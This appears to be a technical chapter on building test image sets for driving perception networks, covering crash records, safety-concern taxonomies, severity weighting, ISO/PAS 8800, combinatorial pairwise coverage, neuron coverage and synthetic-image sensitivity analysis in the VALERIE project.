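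The records also omit some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the most serious cases may be the most likely to go missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal records with redacted passages. The records also miss cases where a detector fails to see a pedestrian but the supervising driver brakes in time, because there is no crash to report.

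The cause of a widely reported crash can remain uncertain. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, let alone that the flares and flashing lights had confused the cameras. A tester can still add night scenes with flares to her set, but she should record their effect as suspected, so that nobody later cites the crash as proof.

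A test set built from crashes can also end up testing only for the last failure. After the Florida crash, a tester might have collected hundreds of images of white trailers under bright skies. But low contrast also affects small dark objects. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that in October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main obstacle to operating the company's robotaxis later at night in Austin was avoiding grey kittens on grey tarmac. The trailer images would not have tested for that, but a tester who had written down "object and background have nearly the same brightness" could have thought of the kitten without waiting for an accident.

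## Bosch's safety concerns and the errors that matter

Low contrast only partly explains why a detector misses a grey kitten on grey tarmac. The developers may have trained the network on too few small animals, or the network may detect kittens well but miss them when the image is slightly noisier. Each cause requires different test images and repairs. Engineers at Bosch call such causes "safety concerns" and trace how each one could lead to harm.

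### A stop sign the network has never seen

Abrecht and colleagues place the safety concern at the start of ISO 21448's cause-and-effect model. In their example, a car encounters an unfamiliar type of road sign that requires it to stop.

| Link in the chain | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | The source of a weakness | The training data contained no similar signs |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness itself | The network does not generalise to such signs |
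| Triggering condition | The circumstance that activates it | The sign appears in front of the camera |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output | The network does not recognise the sign correctly |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the car may then do | The car does not stop |

An unfamiliar sign does not always lead to danger. A network sometimes classifies a sign correctly although it has never seen one like it. It may also mistake a new sign that requires stopping for a different one that requires stopping too. A classification score counts this like any other error, but the car stops and nobody is in danger.

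Two chains can also lead to the same wrong output. Suppose the network usually recognizes stop signs but misses one because someone has added an adversarial patch to the scene, which is a pattern designed to fool networks. The car again fails to stop, but now the cause is the network's brittleness. Photographs of foreign stop signs would neither expose this weakness nor help repair it. Abrecht and colleagues therefore start from the causes rather than from a list of wrong outputs.

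### From nine concerns to fourteen

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues published the original list of nine concerns in 2020. Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that list, presented a longer one in 2023 and revised it in 2024 after discussions with safety experts and engineers. They kept six of the original concerns, split the concern that the data approximate the real world poorly into four, and broadened the concerns about unreliable confidence values and about metrics that neglect safety. They also added two concerns, about how developers build a network and about the gap between what developers intend and what they get.

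The fourteen concerns fall into four categories. Abrecht and colleagues do not rate how much test images can help with each, so the last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| Category | Concern | Meaning | Can test images help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can describe the operating conditions down to the pixels | No |
| Open world | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | The data lack some conditions or objects | Yes |
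| Open world | Distributional shift over time | The world or the sensor changes after training | Yes |
| Data | Leakage | Test data are not independent of development | No |
| Data | Insufficient labelling quality | The reference answers contain mistakes | No |
| Data | Susceptibility to biases | Imbalances in the data affect performance | Yes |
| Data | Domain mismatch | Development and operation use different kinds of data | Yes |
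| Network | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Design decisions have side effects | Partly |
| Network | Uncertainty quantification | Confidence values are unreliable | Yes |
| Network | Brittleness | Small changes to the input cause large changes in the output | Yes |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | People cannot follow how the network reaches its output | No |
| Evaluation | Misalignment | Intention, specification and implementation differ | No |
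| Evaluation | Safety-agnostic evaluation | Scores ignore how dangerous an error is | No |
| Evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Nobody knows how the network handles what the data lack | Partly |

The concerns overlap. For example, heavy snow missing from the training data is both a gap in coverage and a domain mismatch. Abrecht and colleagues accept the overlap because one remedy can then address several concerns.

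### Test images for four of the concerns

To test for brittleness, testers need pairs or series of images that differ very little. Video is an easy source, since a pedestrian hardly changes from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 8 of 40 frames, recorded at 20 frames per second. If the misses are scattered, tracking software can probably bridge the gaps. If they are consecutive, the detector loses the pedestrian for 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Recall is 80% in both cases, so testers have to keep the frames in order and score the longest gap as well. They can also change the context. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto the picture. A tester might check the reverse, whether the detector still recognises a person who is carrying a ladder.

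To test for distributional shift over time, testers need images of whatever is new on the road. Electric scooters were missing from many datasets when they appeared, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians. The box would be in the right place, but the wrong class could lead the planner to underestimate how far the rider will travel. In two seconds a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 metres, while a scooter rider at 20 km/h covers 11. Useful test images show riders from several sides, some with the scooter hidden behind a parked car. Testers could not have taken these pictures before the scooters existed, so they have to keep adding to this part of the test set as new things appear. They can prepare for an ageing lens or sensor in advance.

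To check for domain mismatch, testers can mount the camera used in development next to the one used in production cars and record the same scenes with both. If the detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians with one camera and 85 with the other, the difference is not due to the scenes.

Unreliable confidence values need images for which the network should be unsure. Many classifiers convert their internal scores into percentages with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a classifier knows three signs and gives the unfamiliar stop sign a score of 4 for "give way", 1 for "no entry" and 0 for "speed limit". The confidence in "give way" is

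e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 94%

although none of the three answers is correct. The percentages have to add up to 100 over the known classes, so there is no room for "something else". Testers can collect signs from outside the training data and check how often the confidence stays high. That requires storing the confidence for every image along with the pass or fail.

### Concerns beyond the reach of any image

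Adding images does not fix leakage, which comes from how developers divide or reuse them. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from many cities, assigns each city to only one of its training, validation and test sets. Developers need a second annotator to address poor labels and a different scoring method to address safety-agnostic evaluation.

Incomprehensibility and misalignment are harder to remedy. A test image shows what the network outputs but not how the network produced it, and two networks with the same score can have entirely different unnoticed weaknesses. If nobody wrote down an intention, testers can check it only by noticing that a result looks wrong.

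Ordinary test images can reveal some side effects of design decisions. For example, if developers emphasise rare but important scenes in training, these images may reveal that performance on common scenes has suffered. They won't reveal every side effect, so Abrecht and colleagues also want developers to justify the decisions themselves. Each new photograph of a rare case removes only one unknown. Some rare cases, such as a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden, may be impossible to handle with a camera alone.

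### Why an average score ignores severity

Safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure times severity, or how often something happens times how bad it is. A test set drawn at random from operation reflects exposure, since common situations appear often. The average score on that set doesn't account for severity, because it counts every object equally.

Suppose detectors A and B each find 96 of 100 pedestrians. Ten of the pedestrians are close to the car's path and ninety are far away. A misses four of the near ones, and B misses four of the distant ones. If each near pedestrian counts ten times as much as a distant one, the total weight is 190, and the scores are

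A: (190 − 40) / 190 = 79%

B: (190 − 4) / 190 = 98%

With a weight of two instead of ten, they would be 93% and 96%. B is better either way, but the size of the gap depends on the weight, which someone has to justify. Abrecht and colleagues warn that equal weights may underestimate a network's safety performance. Equal weights do underestimate B, but they also overestimate A, which is the more dangerous mistake.

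Classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck, but the standard loss function for training classifiers ignores this difference. Accuracy scores also ignore timing, although a correct bounding box that arrives too late can do as much harm as a missing one.

### Which vehicles perception must not miss

Weights like the ones above are easier to defend if they follow from the traffic situation. For motorways, Mori and colleagues use German traffic law to derive a yes-or-no answer to whether the perception function has to detect an object. Because the law covers driving much more than perception, they start from drivers' duties, such as being able to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The perception function has to detect any object that could create such a duty under worst-case assumptions.

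For a vehicle ahead, the method compares the free gap with

g = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2a

Here v₁ is the car's own speed, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time, set to 1.5 seconds. The highest acceleration or deceleration that tyres and road allow is a = 10 m/s², and the braking the car can guarantee is b = 7 m/s². The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it reacts, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. The vehicle ahead is relevant if the actual gap is smaller than g.

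When both drive at 108 km/h, or 30 m/s, the result is

g = 45 + 11 + 145 − 45 = 156 metres

The common advice to keep two seconds behind the vehicle ahead gives only 60 metres. The difference comes mostly from assuming that the car accelerates as hard as physically possible during its reaction time. It would go from 108 to 162 km/h in a second and a half, which no ordinary car can do. If it held its speed, g would be 64 metres.

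Similar formulas cover vehicles behind, oncoming vehicles and lane changes in front of faster traffic. An object counts as relevant if any one formula classes it as relevant. Mori and colleagues applied the formulas to vehicle paths from drone videos of German motorways. Vehicles ahead were relevant up to about 250 metres away and other vehicles up to about 400 metres, which is close to the length of the filmed road sections. Because these distances vary with the situation, the authors consider a fixed circle around the car unsuitable for motorways.

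The method is designed to count too many objects as relevant rather than too few, which makes the demands on perception stricter. That suits a safety argument, but it means the method will filter out few test images. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 250 metres away is about 5 pixels wide, so on a motorway nearly every vehicle that can be made out in the image will count as relevant. The method also does not rank the relevant vehicles by urgency, and a pedestrian at a city kerb would need different equations.

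No one has validated the method either. Mori and colleagues suggest running a traffic prediction model twice, first with all objects and then with only those the method classifies as relevant. If the predictions were worse the second time, the method would have wrongly ruled out an object.

### Defect-based testing of stop signs and railway tracks

Engineers can use severity to decide which errors matter most, but not to find them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow an approach from conventional software testing, where testers start from known types of defect, such as division by zero, and write tests to expose them. They call a test dataset "good" if its problematic inputs can uncover defects, and "adequate" if it uncovers defects of every type the engineers have identified as safety-critical.

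Their process has four steps. The tester chooses a measure of data quality, such as the share of weather conditions in the set, and identifies the type of defect it addresses. If the measure misses its target, she adds images. She then runs the network on the new images and checks whether its performance falls, which would indicate that they contain difficult cases. She can then repeat the procedure with another measure.

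Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and on one that marks railway tracks in images. For stop signs they counted misses, because a missed sign may cause a worse accident than a false detection. For railway tracks they used IoU averaged over all classes, where higher is better.

| Test images | Measure | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with artificial snow | Missed stop signs | 3.33% | 32.6% |
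| Stop signs altered to produce new activation patterns in the network | Missed stop signs | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Other signs with adversarial noise | Signs wrongly read as "stop" | – | 25.82% |
| Railway scenes with artificial fog | Mean IoU | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway scenes with random noise | Mean IoU | 57.89% | 4.93% |

The fog result shows how a test misses a condition that its list of labels leaves out. The railway images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy.

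The very large drops should be read with more caution, because an image altered until it produces a new activation pattern may no longer look like anything a camera would record. If a person could not find the stop sign either, the network has not made a meaningful error. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether adversarial images could occur in the ODD. All the new images in both trials were altered versions of existing ones, although the process is meant for newly collected data.

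Their check for a fall in performance has another drawback. They suggest using it as a filter with a minimum threshold, so a tester would discard relevant new images because the current network handles them well. It is safer to keep those images and use the fall as a sign that the search is going in a useful direction.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of test data

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives car makers a common framework for decisions of this kind. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, to systems that use AI, and applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It sets out principles for a safety argument that each project has to make for itself. It does not prescribe detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because the applications differ too much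 and the technology changes too quickly. For datasets, it describes a life cycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, accompanied by a safety analysis.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) list nine dataset properties from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete dataset covers the defined operating conditions, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. It would be incomplete if it had few images of close obstacles, or none taken at night for a car meant to drive at night. Independence rules out leakage between training and test data.

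The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a dataset meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it suits its intended use. One requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues work through is that a dataset have at least 10,000 fully annotated images, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. But 10,000 annotated pictures of the same empty road would pass, even if they didn't suit the intended use. Another requirement allows pedestrians to be up to 70% hidden, so one who is 70.1% hidden fails. Annotators can hardly judge occlusion that precisely, and the limit also excludes some of the pedestrians who are hardest to detect.

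Error guessing is better at finding relevant images. Experts use their experience with similar systems to predict failures that the requirements don't cover, then build tests for them. In the paper's example, a vision system mistakes shadows for obstacles, so the testers create synthetic images of such shadows and look for real ones in existing datasets. The case study also describes the opposite danger, that strong contrast between sun and shade hides a pedestrian. It proposes rendering such scenes and adding them to the test set as evidence of safety. But it does not run a detector on them, so the images are so far evidence only that the testers considered shadows.

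A small test set could show the same road with a lamp post's shadow across the lane, under cloud, and with a black bag where the shadow was. The correct output is a free road for the first two images and an obstacle for the third. Without the image of the bag, a detector that ignores every dark patch would pass.

Detecting an obstacle that isn't there can be as harmful as missing a real one, depending on the traffic behind. Applied to a following vehicle, Mori and colleagues' formula implies that emergency braking for a shadow could affect any vehicle within 156 metres behind if both are travelling at 108 km/h. On an empty road, the same error causes only delay and discomfort.

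### Whether harmless errors deserve a place

Testers could therefore use only images in which an error would be dangerous. Annotation is expensive, and developers who spend months improving detection of people behind barriers may neglect people at the kerb. A high score on harmless cases could also make the system look safer than it is.

However, harmless situations can supply far more examples of a weakness than dangerous ones. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in dark coats, wherever they stand. A tester has 400 images of such pedestrians, but the car could hit the person in only 20 of them. If she uses just those 20, she can expect one miss, and the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With all 400, she can expect 20 misses, enough to notice that dark coats are the problem.

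This works only if the same cause operates in both situations, which is not always true. With a focal length of 700 pixels again, a person 1.75 metres tall is about 12 pixels high at 100 metres and 122 pixels high at 10 metres. A detector that misses the small figure may easily detect the large one. Before treating the distant miss as a warning, the tester should take a second picture of the person close to the car, with the same coat, light and background.

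Whether an error is harmless also depends on the rest of the car. Many misclassifications are harmless if the planner slows down for any unclassified object. With a later planner, the same errors may become dangerous even though the detector has not changed.

The better rule is to include an image if the error it might expose has a cause that could also do harm elsewhere. Testers then consider severity afterwards, when they decide which errors to repair first and whether the car is ready for the road. The unfamiliar stop sign therefore stays in the test set even while the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, because after the next retraining the network might read it as "priority road". The testers record the wrong class and the harmless outcome separately.

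## Combinatorial test sets that cover pairs of conditions

A detector may recognise a stop sign on a dry night or a rainy day but miss it on a rainy night. Drops on the windscreen scatter light from oncoming headlights, which disturbs the image far more in the dark than at noon. Testers therefore need images that combine conditions, but they can't collect every combination. Twenty conditions with two values each give about a million combinations (2²⁰), and forty give about a trillion.

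Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software testing, reduces the number of tests needed by covering every combination of a few conditions, such as every pair, instead of every combination of all the conditions.

### Four tests instead of eight

Suppose a tester varies only the time of day, the road surface and the colour of a pedestrian's coat, with two values each. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values.

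| Test | Time | Road | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Pale |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Pale |

The three conditions form three pairings (time and road, time and coat, road and coat), each with four pairs of values, so there are 12 pairs to cover. Each test contains three of them, and in this example no pair appears twice.

Pairwise coverage is the share of all possible pairs that appear in at least one test. More generally, t-wise coverage is the share of all possible combinations of t values, each from a different condition. The four tests contain every pair but only four of the eight triples, so they reach 100% pairwise coverage and 50% three-wise coverage. A detector that fails only on dark coats on wet roads at night would pass all four tests.

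### A pedestrian at a junction

Gladisch and colleagues applied the method to a scene from the Euro NCAP car safety tests, in which a child crosses a junction in front of an approaching car. Their model has ten dimensions. There are four times of day, five street conditions, three kinds of sky and three ways of moving (walking, jogging and cycling). The other six dimensions have two values each: fog, rain, reflections on the road, shadows on the road, adult or child, and low or high contrast with the background. This gives

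4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2⁶ = 11,520 states

They then added the rule that a wet or icy street always shows reflections. This rule excludes half the states for two of the five street conditions, or a fifth of all states, and leaves 9,216 states.

PICT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, covered all 321 allowed pairs with 21 tests. At least 20 are necessary because each of the four times of day has to appear with each of the five street conditions. Covering all 2,217 triples took 73 tests. The reduction in tests gets smaller as the number of values in each combination increases. Covering every combination of eight values took 4,393 tests, almost half the number of states.

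The 321 pairs include some strange ones, such as rain with a clear sky. Testers can add rules to exclude these, but a rule that is too strict also removes real cases. For example, a rule against rain on a dry street would exclude the first minute of a shower.

Gladisch and colleagues already had eight scenarios for this junction, and these covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or about 54.5%. PICT added 15 tests to cover the rest. The total of 23 tests is only two more than in a set built from scratch, so it makes sense to reuse existing images.

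They also drew 100 random sets of test descriptions for each set size. Sets of 21 missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two.

This comparison makes random collection look better than it would in practice, because the draws gave each value of a dimension the same chance. Snow at night, for example, had a 1 in 20 chance in each draw, so a set of 50 would miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. If a fleet drives at night 20% of the time and meets snow 1% of the time, independently of the hour, the pair occurs in 0.2% of its images. A random sample of 50 images would miss it 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would still miss it 14% of the time.

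### Adding a condition later

Testers often discover a new condition after they have built the test set. Gladisch and colleagues tested the effect of adding a condition to a larger model of roads and lanes, which had 15 dimensions and 1.8 trillion states. PICT covered all pairs in this model with 420 tests. Adding road friction with four values quadrupled the number of states, but a new set still needed only 420 tests, because varying friction across the existing tests was enough to cover the new pairs.

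If all the old tests had normal friction, PICT had to add 63 tests. When the old tests had random friction values instead, nine of ten trials needed no new tests and the other needed one. So it is worth varying and recording details such as clothing or parked cars even before anyone suspects that they matter.

### Measuring the coverage of existing recordings

To measure coverage in existing images, testers need to know which conditions each image shows. Public datasets rarely record this in enough detail, so Gladisch and colleagues used the labels that annotators had drawn for object classes. They treated each class as a dimension with two values, present or absent, and counted it as present if it covered at least 50 pixels.

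| Images | Number | Classes | Pairs to cover | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 (Audi's driving recordings) | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Three labels unrelated to streets account for 195 of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the Cityscapes training images. These labels, for the car's own body, the area outside the region of interest and licence plates, have the same value in every image, and a label that never changes misses half its pairs with every other label. Without them, coverage would be about 98%. The validation images have a more interesting gap, because none of them shows a tunnel.

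In principle, 13 images could cover all the Cityscapes pairs, so thousands of images with 89.8% coverage may contain a lot of repetition. A set recorded entirely at noon could also reach 100% coverage, because the labels do not include the time of day.

Software can supply some of the missing descriptions. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) labels driving scenes by the types of traffic conflict they contain, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. It uses 68 types from a large American study of everyday driving. It first trains a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, to assign the labels. It then trains a smaller network to reproduce them from data the car's own software has already computed. The smaller network takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

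On 2,000 test scenes, the small network's average precision was 0.82 and its average recall was 0.79. The reference labels came mostly from an automated annotator, so agreement with human judgement could be lower. False labels are a particular problem for coverage because a single one can mark a missing type as present. If a collection of 90,000 scenes contains no example of some rare conflict, a false alarm rate of 0.1% still produces 90 false examples. Someone should look at one of the scenes labelled with a rare type before counting that type as covered. The 68 conflict types describe only how vehicles meet, so a collection could cover all of them without containing any foggy images.

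### What a covered pair guarantees

In a complete pairwise set, every pair of conditions the model allows appears in at least one test description. The images cover the same pairs only if each one shows what its description requires. Testers can render the images or photograph real scenes, but either way someone has to define the conditions, such as what counts as fog.

The guarantee does not extend to conditions outside the model, such as dirt on the lens.

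It also does not extend to other images that fit the same description, which can be easier or harder, as with glare. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the children in images that fit "child, night, fog, low contrast". One such image has a 30% chance of exposing the weakness, while nine independent images have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. Nine images for each of the 21 descriptions would make 189, which is still a small test set.

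One condition can also hide another. If shadows and low contrast appear together only in a description that also calls for thick fog, the fog may hide the shadows, and the pair would count as covered without having been tested. Testers can avoid this by using a graded fog condition or adding a second test for the pair in clear air.

Coverage does not depend on how the detector performs, so a detector could fail all 21 images of a set with 100% coverage. Gladisch and colleagues measured only coverage and did not report running a detector on their images. If a detector failed one of the images, the cause would not be obvious, because a description with ten values contains 45 pairs of values.

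### Whether two factors are enough for a neural network

Testers stop at pairs because of experience with conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of programs for spacecraft and medical devices, in which many errors came from a single input or from two inputs together. This is plausible for code that people write. A programmer may handle leap years and time-zone changes correctly on their own but forget the case where both occur, and any test that combines them reveals the mistake.

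A neural network adds up many small influences rather than running a specific line of code for rain at night, so several disturbances that are harmless alone could together cause an error. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 in a clear image, each disturbance lowers this by 0.15, and the threshold is 0.5. With any two disturbances, the confidence is 0.6 and the detector still finds the pedestrian, but with three it is 0.45 and the detector misses them. A pairwise set may still expose this error, because most of its tests contain more than two disturbances, but it does not guarantee that every combination of three appears.

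In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues treat the few-factor rule as a hypothesis for neural networks. They tested three networks that calculate a steering angle from camera images. From 19 images, they produced variants with changes such as blur, rotation and higher contrast. For each image, they kept only the changes that, applied alone, shifted every network's steering by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then combined these changes in pairwise sets.

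For one image, 29 of 121 combined tests moved the Autumn network's steering beyond that tolerance, and 95 moved the Chauffeur network's steering beyond it. The third network, Rambo, stayed within the tolerance on every test for eight of the 19 images. Each change had been harmless alone, so the large shifts must have come from combining them.

That is good evidence for testing combinations, but it does not show that pairs are enough. Each test could apply up to seven changes at once, and the experiment does not separate failures caused by two changes from failures that needed five. Some combinations of rotation and shifting may also have changed the correct steering angle, in which case a different output is not necessarily an error.

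*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examined more directly whether results for one or two changes predict results for three or four. The researchers used four image tasks, including traffic signs and objects in street scenes, and one text task. Each change had five strengths plus "none", so three changes gave 6³ = 216 combinations, 91 with at most two changes and 125 with all three. The researchers tested the network on the 91, trained a statistical model on the results, and used that model to predict the network's accuracy on the other 125.

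More than 90% of the predictions for single combinations were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this count includes the combinations used for training. For groups of combinations, the reported overall error was below 7%. In the hardest group, where all three changes were strong and every result had to be predicted, the error reached 10.9 percentage points. The method needed 60–80% fewer network runs. For the same number of tests, training on the simplest combinations first gave better predictions than training on a random selection.

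These results support a weaker claim than the one from conventional software. Suppose three changes act independently and, when applied alone, reduce a network's accuracy to 90%, 80% and 70%. The three pairs then give 72%, 63% and 56%, and all three changes together give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. The results for one or two changes predict the last figure exactly, but some images still fail only under all three changes. A tester who required at least 55% accuracy and tested only pairs would pass every pair and miss the unacceptable triple. Accuracy also tended to fall in the experiments as the number of changes rose.

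Average accuracy also doesn't identify which images the system will fail on. Arif and colleagues warn that their predictions can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and they recommend running some tests with three changes where testers suspect this. For a safety-critical detector, it is sensible to cover all triples of the conditions considered most dangerous, and pairs for the rest. In the junction model, covering all triples needs only 73 descriptions.

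### Letting a network find the conditions

All of these methods need people to choose the conditions. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) derives them from the training images with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. For handwritten digits, nine numbers were enough to capture variations such as slant and stroke thickness.

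The researchers divided the range of each number into 20 equally probable intervals. They built a set of combinations that covered every triple of intervals and had the autoencoder turn each combination into a new image. They could also deliberately produce rare images by restricting the combinations to values far from the centre of the distribution. The new images had no labels, so the researchers gave them to two networks trained for the same task and counted a fault when the networks disagreed. For tasks with a numerical output, the two outputs had to differ in sign and by a minimum amount to count as a fault.

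| Images | Faults among common images | Faults among very rare images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Aircraft runways | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare images produced more faults in four of the five datasets, but not in the only road-driving dataset. The autoencoder also reproduced the driving images worst by one of the paper's measures, so the driving images counted as rare may not show rare situations. Disagreement between the two networks is also an imperfect sign of error, because it misses every image on which both make the same mistake.

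Random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many common images to cover all the triples. For very rare images, it had not covered them all after an hour and up to 1.7 billion attempts. This comparison measured coverage and time, not faults, so it doesn't show whether covering triples exposes more errors than a random set of the same size. Dola and colleagues did count faults when they compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, an existing search method. Among common digits, SINVAD found 842 faults in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671. A second, rearranged round of CIT4DNN raised its total to 1,339 in under a minute.

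Because the learned conditions have no names, a tester who sees that a triple of intervals is missing cannot easily tell a camera team what to photograph. The autoencoder also learns only from the images it receives, so if none of them shows snow, snow will not be among its conditions.

### Neuron coverage

Other researchers measure coverage inside the network under test. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's units, called neurons, whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, the share of a conventional program's statements that the tests have run.

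*DeepXplore* (2017) argues for neuron coverage with an experiment in which ten random inputs ran all of each network's code but activated at most 34% of its neurons. Code coverage is useless here because every image runs the same code. However, the experiment does not show that activating the remaining neurons would reveal errors.

The steering experiments give some reason to doubt that high neuron coverage indicates a thorough test. Most of the 19 original images activated about 10% of Rambo's neurons, but two activated more than 70% each, so even a single image can reach high coverage. For several other images, the combined changes increased the number of active neurons in one part of Rambo more than tenfold, while its steering stayed within the tolerance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the relation between neuron coverage and faults to later work.

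Studies that directly compared neuron coverage with fault detection have reached different conclusions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether neuron coverage and several refinements of it correlated with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed up an earlier finding that tests designed to raise coverage uncover defects less effectively than gradient-based tests, which use the pixel changes calculated to increase a network's error the most. But retraining with gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two kinds of test appear to expose different weaknesses.

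*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) defends a newer measure based on the distribution of outputs across a whole layer of neurons. The paper reports that this measure correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. It also argues that some older measures rise because artificial noise pushes neurons outside their usual range, whether or not the image causes an error. The newer measure is also disputed, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews it with new experiments.

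When a test set lacks a pair such as "snow and night", testers know to collect images on a snowy night. A measure of neuron coverage would give them little help in choosing the next image, even if it correlated well with faults, because an inactive neuron comes with no description of the conditions to photograph.

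## Synthetic images that measure sensitivity in the VALERIE project

Testers can use a rendering program to turn a description such as "child, night, low contrast" into an image, then render it again with only one value changed. Recorded images rarely allow this, so the hazard tags in WildDash can't fully separate the effect of darkness from that of tunnels.

Researchers at Intel Labs in Germany built such a system, called VALERIE, as part of KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe perception for automated driving. They published their first experiments in 2020 and more in 2022. The doctoral thesis *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) brings these experiments together.

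### Three layers and a list of parameters

VALERIE varies an image in three layers. In the scene layer, a generator lays out a street and fills it with objects from a database. For the 2022 experiments, the database held about 500 models, including about 60 buildings and 180 people. Placement rules control where each object may stand and how densely objects are placed, and the generator rejects positions where objects would collide. It chooses positions at random from a stored starting value, so the team can reproduce any scene exactly. It builds only what the camera can see, unlike simulators for complete test drives, which need a large virtual world. In 2022, all streets were flat and rectangular, so the generator could not produce a pedestrian just beyond the crest of a hill.

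The second layer keeps the scene and changes its parameters, such as a person's position, the object in front of them or the time of day. The third layer imitates the camera by adding noise, blur and other artifacts to the finished picture.

The team lists everything that can vary and calls this list the validation parameter space. Each entry has a name, a type, a minimum and a maximum. For a test run, an engineer selects some of the entries and sets a range and a step size for each. Moving a person from 1.5 to 5.5 metres in steps of 1 metre gives five positions. Combining these with eight directions for the person to face and ten times of day gives 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 scenes, and applying 21 noise levels to each scene gives 8,400 images. VALERIE's controller can work through every combination or draw combinations at random.

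Rendering one image took 10 to 15 minutes, so rendering the 400 scenes on a single server would take about three to four days. The noise levels add little time because the third layer can reuse the same renderings.

The program also records the conditions in each image. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) presents a dataset that lists each object's position, distance and angle to the camera, and how much of each person is hidden by other objects, so nobody has to estimate from the picture whether a pedestrian is 20% or 30% hidden.

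### Sensitivity and the search for edge cases

Sensitivity is the change in a score divided by the change in one parameter, with all other parameters held fixed:

sensitivity = (new score − old score) / (new value − old value)

Suppose a pedestrian moves step by step behind a parked van, and testers score the network by the share of the pedestrian's visible pixels that it labels correctly. They accept a score of 50% or more.

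| Position | Score | Change per metre since the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 92% | – |
| 2.5 m | 88% | −4 points |
| 3.5 m | 71% | −17 points |
| 4.5 m | 34% | −37 points |
| 5.5 m | 10% | −24 points |

The sensitivity is small at the start and largest between 3.5 and 4.5 metres, so a single number for sensitivity to position would leave out most of the information in the series.

The result also changes from acceptable to failed between 3.5 and 4.5 metres. The VALERIE team calls a parameter setting where this happens an edge case. An edge case in this sense can be an ordinary pedestrian beside an ordinary van, whereas other authors use the term for something rare.

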